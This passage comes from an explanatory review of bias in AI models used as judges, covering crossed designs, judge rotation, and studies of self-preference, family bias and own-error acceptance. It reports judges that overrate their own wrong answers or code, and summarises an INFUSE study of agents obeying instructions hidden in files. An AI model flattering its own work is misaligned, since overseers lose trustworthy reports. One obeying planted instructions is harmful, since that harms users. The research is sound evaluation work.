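[own(A) − own(B)] − [outside(A) − outside(B)]

Quality cancels because both judges score the same outputs. Each judge's leniency and the constant match effect also cancel. The remainder is the same-model judge's reaction to the prompt change minus the outside judge's reaction, plus noise.

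In the reversal example, suppose an outside critic catches 70 percent of the errors under both prompts, so it reports errors in 14 percent of A's answers and 17.5 percent of B's. The same-model critic makes B look 2 points better than A, while the outside critic makes it look 3.5 points worse. The 5.5-point discrepancy shows that the prompt affects at least one of the critics, but not which one.

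The team needs ground truth for that. It draws a random sample of answers from each prompt, has people or tests establish which are wrong, and calculates each critic's catch rate separately for A and B. Combining the prompts would hide the problem. If the team samples 200 answers from each prompt and the own critic catches 44 of the 90 errors in total, its combined catch rate is 49 percent, which hides the drop from 60 percent on one prompt to 40 percent on the other.

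Such samples have to be fairly large, because only the wrong answers count toward the catch rate. With 40 errors from A and 50 from B, the difference between catch rates of 60 and 40 percent is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Checking only the answers on which the critics disagree takes less work and shows which critic is wrong in those cases, but it cannot find errors that both accept.

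Adding more judges does not replace the sample. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein gave more weight to judges that agreed more with the others. This weighting made six randomly scoring judges harmless when they were added to a panel of four. But when five judges with the same systematic error were added to the four instead, those five became the apparent consensus and the ranking inverted.

Even if the ground truth shows that the judge using the generator's own model is wrong, the shared model may not be the cause. The judge might overrate the style that prompt B produces, whichever model writes it. The team can check by running both prompts on a second generator. If a GPT judge overrates prompt B's essays only when GPT wrote them, the shared model is the likely cause. If it overrates Claude's essays from prompt B by the same amount, the cause is a general preference for that style.

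### Rotating the judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, applied the crossed design to models instead of prompts. Five models answered 80 two-part questions from MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, and the same five models scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The results for two of them show how much of a judge's bias can cancel:

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.2 | Score for Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
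|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 8.02 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 8.98 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.88 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 8.20 | +0.47 |

The scores in each column differ by more than a point and a half, but four of the five judges, including Gemini itself, put GPT-5.2 behind Gemini by nearly the same margin. Gemini was the most lenient judge on this benchmark, but its leniency cancels out because it raised both models' scores by about the same amount. GPT-5.2 is the exception. It scored its own answers 0.47 points ahead, so using it as the only judge would have changed the winner. Its scores may reflect merits that the other judges' scores don't, since there was no ground truth for these answers.

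Zhu and colleagues divide each score into parts, much like the equation at the start of this section:

score = panel average + question effect + answer effect + judge's offset + remainder

The panel average is the score a model would get from all five judges in the long run. The question effect reflects how hard a question is for that model, and the answer effect reflects chance differences between its attempts. A judge's offset is how far its scores lie above or below the panel average. Zhu and colleagues estimate the offsets separately for each evaluated model, so an offset includes both the judge's general leniency and any bias for or against that model.

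More questions and more answers shrink every part except the judge's offset. If the researcher draws K judges at random from a pool of T, the offset contributes this much variance to the final score:

(variance of the offsets ÷ K) × (T − K) ÷ (T − 1)

Only a larger K reduces the variance from the offset, which reaches zero when the researcher uses the whole pool. With one judge and one answer per question, the offset accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score.

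Using all five judges on every answer would cost five times as much. CyclicJudge instead shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share. The offsets sum to zero across the panel by definition, so they cancel in the average at the price of a single judge. Zhu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing subsets of their data, with five judge calls per question, and checking how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

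| How the judges are assigned | Share of draws with a different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, the figure for rotation fell to 0.2 percent. With one judge it stayed at about half.

Rotation cancels only each judge's average offset from the panel, so a bias that all five judges share remains in the score. If a judge is harsh on some questions and mild on others, the method treats that variation as noise.

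A team comparing two prompts could rotate judges across questions, preferably using the same judge for both prompts on each question. If the generator's own model is one of five judges and only its bias differs between the prompts, a fifth of the distortion d(A) − d(B) remains in the result. Leaving that model out of the panel removes the match effect. The other judges' biases for or against each prompt's outputs remain, but they may partly offset one another, as the length biases did in *CoEval*, where the correlation between length and the panel's average score was only 0.01.

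### Rankings of models under different judges

Zhu and colleagues also used MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated therapy conversations scored from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the more specific scoring criteria may leave less room for a judge's own taste. However, the margins varied widely. Claude led GPT-5.2 by 0.16 points with Llama as judge and by 1.45 with Claude itself as judge. The ranking is enough for a team that only wants to know which model is better, but a team deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price also needs a reliable margin.

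*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in chess commentary and looked into its causes. Models explained moves, and a judge with access to chess software checked their claims one by one. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the writers, so Hebbar and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of checkable claims that each judge found false.

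| Writer | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 grows from 2.0 to 9.6 points. Each judge found fewer errors in its own commentary than the other judge did. Hebbar and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that GPT-5.4 had accepted errors that Gemini caught. It had also rejected valid claims in Gemini's commentary.

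One such claim was that White cannot prevent a certain knight move. GPT-5.4 marked it false after finding that the move was still legal after several White replies, but this evidence supports the claim. Gemini tested a White move that would have stopped the knight and found that it badly weakened White's position. So part of Gemini's leniency towards its own commentary came from more accurate judging, which the scores alone could not have shown.

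Four strong amateur chess players provided some ground truth by checking 50 claims. They agreed with GPT-5.4 83 to 94 percent of the time when it had called a claim false, but only 14 to 57 percent of the time when it had accepted one. All four players were highly confident that 29 of the claims were false. GPT-5.4 had accepted 21 percent of these, and it accepted 48 percent without the chess software.

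Other checks found smaller effects. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the files and other material they read. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the 19 models tested, judged whether each attack had succeeded. On 2,996 runs that Claude and Gemini models also judged, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 points more lenient towards its own family. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.92 to 0.95. The three judges together agreed with people at a kappa of 0.92, but GPT-4o-mini alone reached only 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks.

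Apartsin and Aperstein measured family bias by comparing judges, as in the crossed design. They calculated how much more GPT-4o-mini favoured itself over a rival than the Claude and Gemini judges favoured it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was +0.04 for clinical reasoning and −0.04 for both legal analysis and drug interactions. They then removed from the panel any judge from the same company as the model under evaluation. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016.

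The panel helps explain why the shifts were so small. One biased judge among three moves the average by a third of its bias, so a bias of 0.04 shifts it by about 0.013. If a team used GPT-4o-mini as its only judge, its scores would shift by the full 0.04. Even a shift of 0.016 could matter in a close comparison, since the two best models in the clinical test were only 0.009 apart, at 0.873 and 0.864.

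Hiding the writer's name from the judge is a common precaution. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this when GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored twelve models' stories, which switch between Chinese and English. It prevents bias based on the name, but a judge can still respond to a familiar style. The judges also decided how important each language switch was to the story, and the most important switches counted three times as much as the least important. Two judges may therefore differ in how they weight the switches as well as in how generously they score, and a difference in weighting may not cancel out when models are compared.

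### From models to prompts

Most of these checks compare models, and prompts may be harder to rank. On MT-Bench, the panel averages for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude were 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, while Qwen scored 7.13. Four of the five judges put Qwen last, but the judges disagreed about which model was best. Two versions of a prompt for the same model will often score as close together as those top three models. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 3.2 percent of runs for one model and 41.9 percent for another. When the spread is that wide, judges can largely agree on the ranking and still disagree about a difference of two percentage points.

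*INFUSE* does compare prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on a set of especially effective attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and found that adding explicit warnings about hidden instructions cut the average success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent. A change in the judge's behaviour is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the judge would have to catch successful attacks only about a quarter as often as before.

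A smaller result from the same experiment is less certain. Paraphrasing the input raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points, but GPT-4o-mini was judging itself. Its leniency of 2.4 points towards its own family cancels out if it is the same with and without paraphrasing, but if paraphrasing made the judge less lenient by a similar amount, that could account for the whole increase. The correlations between rankings of models don't show whether the leniency changed.

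The chess study also compared two conditions for the same writer. When Hebbar and colleagues let GPT-5.4 consult the chess software before writing, the share of claims that the GPT-5.4 judge marked false fell from 22.0 to 9.2 percent. The true share probably fell too, because the judge's catch rate would have to drop by more than half to produce this result on its own. But the catch rate may well have changed, because the software removes many simple errors, such as illegal moves, so more of the remaining errors are ones of tactical judgement. If GPT-5.4 misreads the software's results in the same way when it writes and when it judges, it will miss more of these remaining errors. Gemini appears to have rescored only the commentary written with the software, so its scores cannot show whether an outside judge would find as large an improvement.

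## Self-preference: favouring one's own text

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. A strong model may give its own answers high marks because they are better, so measuring self-preference requires an independent estimate of the quality of those answers. Researchers have tried several such estimates, and the size of the bias they report depends a good deal on which one they use.

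### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew wide attention to self-preference in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had models summarise news articles, then asked each model which summaries it had written and which were better. Models trained to recognise their own summaries also came to favour them more.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), suggested a simpler cause, which is that judges reward familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text:

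perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of one in twenty. A model writes by picking tokens it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges scored low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

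A judge should favour only its own text if the cause is recognition, but also text from closely related models if the cause is familiarity. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference correlated with how well a judge recognised its own outputs and with the outputs' length, and less with perplexity. This is some evidence against familiarity as the main cause, though correlations can't establish the cause.

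### When strong models are wrong

The early experiments used tasks such as summarising, where it is hard to tell which output is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

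Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, and they voted for their own answers more often. Those votes were mostly correct. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when the largest Qwen model voted for its own mathematics answer, that answer was the correct one 97 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues call a model's preference for its own answer legitimate when that answer is correct.

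One study defines harmful self-preference as a judge preferring its own wrong answer to a correct one, and measures it using only pairs in which the judge was wrong and the other model was right. In these pairs, strong models preferred their own wrong answers more often than weak models did. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on the multiple-choice questions.

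The two results are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose a model is right and its rival wrong in 96 of 100 pairs, and the reverse is true in the other 4. If the model votes for itself in all 96 and in 3 of the 4, then 97 percent of its votes for itself are correct, yet it has voted for 75 percent of its own errors. Those three bad votes would barely change a ranking of models, but a programmer who relied on the model to catch its own errors would miss three out of four.

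The 86 percent may not measure self-preference. The problems that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong tend to be the hardest for it, and a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. To separate these explanations, we need to know how the judge would have voted if someone else had written the wrong answer.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

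Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran this control. They looked for other models that had failed the same question and had the judge compare one of their wrong answers with the same correct answer. With the other model's answer in place, there is no "self" to prefer, but the question is just as hard. For each question they calculated:

self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

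In symbols, for judge J, reference model R and substitute model K:

Δs(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R)

Here x is the question, o is a model's answer, and s is the probability that J votes for the first of the two answers in the brackets. Both probabilities are averages over the two orders of presentation. If several other models failed the question, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over them too. They then averaged Δs over all the questions that the judge got wrong and that had a substitute, and tested whether the mean was above zero.

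On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1 percent, and for other models' wrong answers with an average probability of 34.1 percent. Self-preference could explain the 20.0-point difference, but the other 34.1 points would have appeared without it. These probabilities are not directly comparable with the 86 percent above, which counts final verdicts.

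| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for others' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

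Llama-3.1-8B backed about a third of its own wrong answers in mathematics, but it was slightly more likely to back other models' wrong answers. The uncontrolled figure alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and of Chen. In 44 percent of the experiments the bias fell to zero or below, and in half it was no longer statistically significant. They define their best-known figure, 89.6 percent, in two different ways. In the abstract, it is the share of all self-preference found in the cases that remain significant. In the body, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's general uncertainty explains, and the remainder is given in the conclusion as 10.4 percent. The detailed results fit the second definition, since the control removes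 about 93 percent of the effect on average across 54 combinations of judge and task.

Judges that disfavour their own answers pull this average up, because a negative difference counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent. The average therefore doesn't mean that each judge keeps a tenth of its apparent bias. Gemma-2-9B kept more than half on open-ended requests, and Qwen2.5-72B kept over a third in mathematics. The remaining bias is concentrated in the larger models. On the multiple-choice questions, it rose steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen model to 19.3 for the largest. The finding by Chen and colleagues that strong models defend their errors more still holds, in a weaker form, though some of these figures rest on few cases, such as the only 20 wrong mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-72B.

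The control assumes that the substitute answers are equally bad. This assumption is easy to defend in mathematics, where both answers are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues also tried only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and only the two models closest to the judge in ability. The results were noisier but mostly in the same direction. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference.

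Summaries are harder to match for quality. We know only that GPT-5 rated both GPT-4's summary and the substitute below a third summary. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better, so GPT-4's score of −22.8 could reflect a sound judgement of quality. The score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, and it doesn't disprove the original finding on summaries.

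Chen and colleagues reported that judges backed their own errors less often when they reasoned at length before voting. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from such reasoning once they subtracted the judges' votes for other models' errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B showed no self-preference when it voted directly (−2.8 points) but a self-preference of 18.4 points when it reasoned first, though the second figure comes from a larger set of questions. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate in general without making it favour its own answers less.

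### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

Self-preference could also make a model reluctant to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each, one edit that fixed the fault without breaking anything else the program could check. The model that had written the draft and a model from another family each accepted or rejected the edit, without being told that a program had approved it.

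Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the authors rejected 15.3 percent of the good edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4 percent. The gap is −5.1 points (95 percent interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive gap would mean that authors resist corrections more than outsiders do. Taken at face value, the interval rules out extra resistance from authors above about 3 points, but authors could be as much as 13 points more willing than outsiders to accept a good edit.

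The comparison is not fully reliable because the outsiders differed greatly in strictness. They rejected 8.8 percent of the edits to GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 43.6 percent of those to Llama's, while all four authors rejected between 13.7 and 17.5 percent. A few strict outsiders could hide a modest resistance among the authors. Guey and Bougault therefore claim only that effects of more than about 13 points are unlikely. The experiment would probably have detected a bias of 20 points, like the largest ones that remained in the previous experiment, but could easily have missed one of 5 points. Testing 340 drafts would roughly halve the width of the interval but would not correct for differences in strictness. To correct for those, Guey and Bougault suggest having all the other models judge every draft.

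When a model rejected a good edit to its own text, its stated reason was nearly always a flaw in the edit. One explanation was that the edit added the required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme. Of 39 such rejections, GPT-4o-mini classified only one as a plain preference for the original. However, these are only stated reasons, and a biased judge can also find a flaw to cite.

The task may leave little room for bias, since whether a draft is in lowercase is hardly a matter of taste. The researchers also avoided the strongest models because those make too few mistakes on IFEval. The models that wrote the drafts judged them in the same conversation, which can also affect a verdict.

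### Bias under objective criteria

Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval, but had twelve models judge whether outputs met each criterion. Their measure is a ratio of false acceptance rates, here the share of failed criteria that the judge marked as met:

self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate for the judge's own outputs ÷ average false acceptance rate for unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own failures the same as other models' failures. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only Gemma-3-27B (1.08) and Qwen3-235B (1.30) were clearly above it. This agrees fairly well with the weak or absent effect in the revision experiment.

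The results were very different for programming. The judges predicted whether a program would pass each of a set of tests, and Pombal and colleagues compared these predictions with the outcomes. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for the open model gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

A ratio of 20 can come from small numbers, for example if a judge wrongly passes 1 percent of other models' failures and 20 percent of its own. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97 percent of its predictions correct, so its few errors were heavily concentrated in its own programs.

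Those programs may simply have been harder to judge, because a strong model's bugs are subtle. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratios within each group. In the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, while gpt-oss-120B's fell to between 1 and 2. Difficulty therefore explains much of gpt-oss-120B's result on hard programs, but less of GPT-5's.

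However, the grouping does not match failures one by one. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it, it will accept the program without favouring its own text. A test like that of Roytburg and colleagues would check whether GPT-5 also accepts other models' programs that fail the same tests for the same reason. Until someone runs this test, the ratio of 20 is strong evidence that GPT-5 overlooks its own bugs, but weaker evidence that it prefers its own code.

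No program can check the answers in medical conversations, so Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, which has more than 48,000 criteria written by people, and took the majority vote of five judges as the standard. After correcting for general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5 above the standard, by 1.9 points, so the majority may have underrated GPT-5's answers. Subtracting those 1.9 points leaves 2.7, which could still change the order of closely matched models. The smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 10.9 points, while the two Llama models were, if anything, less likely to mark their own failures as passes than other models' failures.

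The bias was also stronger for criteria about communication or when to refer someone to emergency care than for criteria about following instructions. A prompt that mainly changes the tone of the answers is therefore more likely to change the judge's self-preference than one that changes a checkable format.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference on IFEval was much stronger when the judge chose between two outputs than when it checked one output against a list or gave it a score. A judge may recognise its own output more easily when it sees it next to another. Most of the experiments with large effects, including those of Chen and colleagues, used such pairs, so their figures may not apply to a judge that scores one essay at a time.

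### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only outputs that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models.

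LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3 percent against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a bias of −22.9 points. Seven of the 20 models often failed to pick the better answer even when the gap in quality was large, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

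Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove the judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though they intend it to. Their formula includes each pair of other models' answers in both orders, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict both times. It therefore corrects only for indecision. If LongCat favours a certain layout and also writes in it, the layout contributes to its 30.7 points, and LongCat might favour any other model that used the layout just as much.

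That would still bias a comparison between LongCat and its rivals in LongCat's favour. But the right remedy depends on the cause. A judge from another company could favour the same layouts as LongCat, and then changing the judge would not help.

Errors in the quality scores could also produce apparent bias. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed only moderately on which answers were better, with a rank correlation of 0.66. If both slightly overrated Claude's answers, Claude would look biased against itself for judging them correctly. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers into groups of equal quality, and their sorting matched the automatic scores for about 80 percent of pairs. The remaining disagreement could explain small differences, but it is unlikely to explain one of 30 points.

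Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both this experiment and the one with criteria. It excused its own failures more often than other models' in programming, treated them about the same on IFEval, and chose its own answers unusually rarely in this experiment. So a bias measured on one task is a poor predictor of how the same judge will behave on another.

### Favouring a relative's text

A judge may also favour text by other models of its family. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 requests and judged all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The analysis describes a judge's score as a sum:

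judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + effect of the criterion + noise

Self-bias applies only when the judge scores its own answer, and family bias only when it scores an answer from a related model. If people rate the judge's answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25 gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, leaving out the other terms.

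Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The study used human scores to measure quality, which is a better standard than another model's scores, but these were noisy. The annotators agreed closely on most answers, mainly because most answers got similar ratings, but agreement was low after a correction for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). A regression that uses a noisy measure of quality corrects for quality too little, so a model that writes better answers than other models can appear to favour itself when it is only recognising the difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study, so their bias may be smaller than it seems.

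In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) added judges from other model families as a control. Their benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences for each pair. They calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did, and subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. Nine of twelve combinations showed a bias of 5.2 to 11.0 points in favour of the related model.

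| Judge | Writer | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | +5.3 |

Only two of the twelve combinations have the same model as judge and writer, and one shows self-preference while the other shows the opposite. The results are therefore mainly evidence that judges favour text from their own model family, though GPT-4o-mini disfavoured GPT-4. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness, at more than 5 points on average, and smallest for safety, at 1.7.

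If all the judges see the same pairs, the human preferences cancel out of these figures, as quality does in the crossed design for comparing prompts. The figures then measure only how far a judge departs from the six control judges. Three of the six were Qwen models, and two often failed to give a valid verdict. If the controls underrated GPT-4's answers, GPT-5 would appear to favour those answers.

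An apparent family bias can also disappear when judges are compared with unrelated ones. Pombal and colleagues note that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on HealthBench. The two larger Gemma judges scored the smallest Gemma model 3.1 and 4.4 points too high. But Qwen3-30B overrated it by 4.9 points and a Llama judge by 3.2 points, so a shared family is not needed to explain the Gemma judges' scores.

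Models from different developers can become related when one is trained on another's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests. They trained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on the answers, so that each "student" learned from one "teacher". The teachers then judged the students against each other.

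For each pair of teachers, Li, Sun and colleagues calculated how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate across both teachers as judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent when Gemini judges, the average is 50 percent and the excess is 10 points, or 20 percent of the average. They did the same for the other teacher's student and averaged the two results.

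| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with a large effect include Gemini. Gemini may favour its own student while the other two show no such bias, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's. The score can't distinguish these cases.

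In further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher. Developers seldom disclose their models' training data, so a team that chooses a judge from another company may unknowingly choose one whose output was used to train its generator.

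## Shared errors: accepting one's own wrong answers

A critic can approve its own mistake even when it has no bias toward its own text. Suppose a model has learned the rule that every fourth year is a leap year. When a user asks for a function that returns the number of days in a year, the model writes one that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. When it reviews the code, it applies the same rule and finds no error, although the function returns 366 for 1900, which had 365 days. Misreading a task has the same effect, because the answer and the review are based on the same misunderstanding.

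The model would have approved the leap-year function just as readily if another model had written it. But other models mostly make different mistakes, and it can catch many of those, so it accepts its own wrong answers more often than theirs overall. This pattern is called own-error acceptance. Self-preference can produce the same pattern, but the remedies differ. Disguising the author may weaken a model's preference for its own text, but it doesn't correct the model's wrong rule for leap years.

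In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that a model may fail to correct its reasoning when it reconsiders an answer without informative feedback from outside. The models they used are now several generations old, but the difficulty does not depend on a particular model, because reconsidering an answer helps only if it brings in something the first attempt lacked.

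Checking an answer is easier than solving the problem when the check uses a different method. Solving an equation may take several steps, but anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, compared two ways of checking. When a model derived the answer again, it was strongly biased towards confirming it. Its verdicts were more balanced, though less accurate overall, when it looked for a contradiction instead. Accuracy is a poor measure of a critic here, since one that accepts everything is usually right if most answers are correct.

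The tendency to accept wrong answers also depends on how hard the error is to see. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for each of 1,929 questions, a model checked wrong answers that it had not written. Some were plausible alternatives by GPT-4o, some were clearly wrong, and some belonged to a different question. The model leaned towards accepting its own answers, but it readily rejected the clearly wrong answers from elsewhere. A model's own errors tend to look plausible to it because it produced them in preference to other answers. A fair test should therefore compare them with real mistakes by other models, not with obviously wrong answers made up for the test.

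### Six models judge each other's errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, called VeriMap, on medical images. Six small vision-language models, which take both images and text, answered questions from five datasets, such as which organ a scan shows or where a finding lies. The same models then judged the answers in a fresh context, seeing only the image, the question and the proposed answer. A text model determined which answers were right by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 samples.

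When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was about 55 percent, where guessing gives 50. These figures imply that they accepted about 81 percent of right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

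A lenient critic would accept many wrong answers whoever wrote them. To separate leniency from own-error acceptance, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, again in a fresh context and without naming the author. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a statistical model of this form:

log odds of acceptance = critic's leniency + plausibility of the generator's errors + dataset + own-error effect + question effects

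The odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. The own-error effect applies only when critic and generator are the same model, and the analysis expresses it as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that a critic treats its own errors like anyone else's. To turn a ratio into a percentage, one needs to know the share p of other models' errors that the critic accepts:

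share of own errors accepted = ratio × p ÷ (1 − p + ratio × p)

The last column below assumes that p is 50 percent, as an illustration.

| Critic | Odds ratio for own errors | Own errors accepted if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

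If a stricter critic accepts only 20 percent of other models' errors, the lowest and highest ratios imply that it accepts 37 and 68 percent of its own. All six ratios were clearly above 1, so every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even with a fresh context and the author hidden.

### Mistaken belief, taste or agreeableness

The odds ratios do not show why the critics accepted their own errors. Jin and colleagues name shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. They reasoned that a critic with a general preference for its own text should favour its right answers as much as its wrong ones, and tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The 7.1-point difference between the two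 gaps (95 percent interval 2.2 to 12.0) suggests that a general preference is not the whole cause.

The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4, −7 for Phi-4, and about zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio.

The 10.5-point bonus for right answers need not come from taste either. A model that gets a question right will tend to accept its own answer, but it may reject another model's right answer because it got that question wrong itself. Consistent beliefs, true or false, would therefore produce a bonus for right answers too. The test shows that own-error acceptance is more than a uniform bonus, but it cannot show how much of that acceptance comes from taste.

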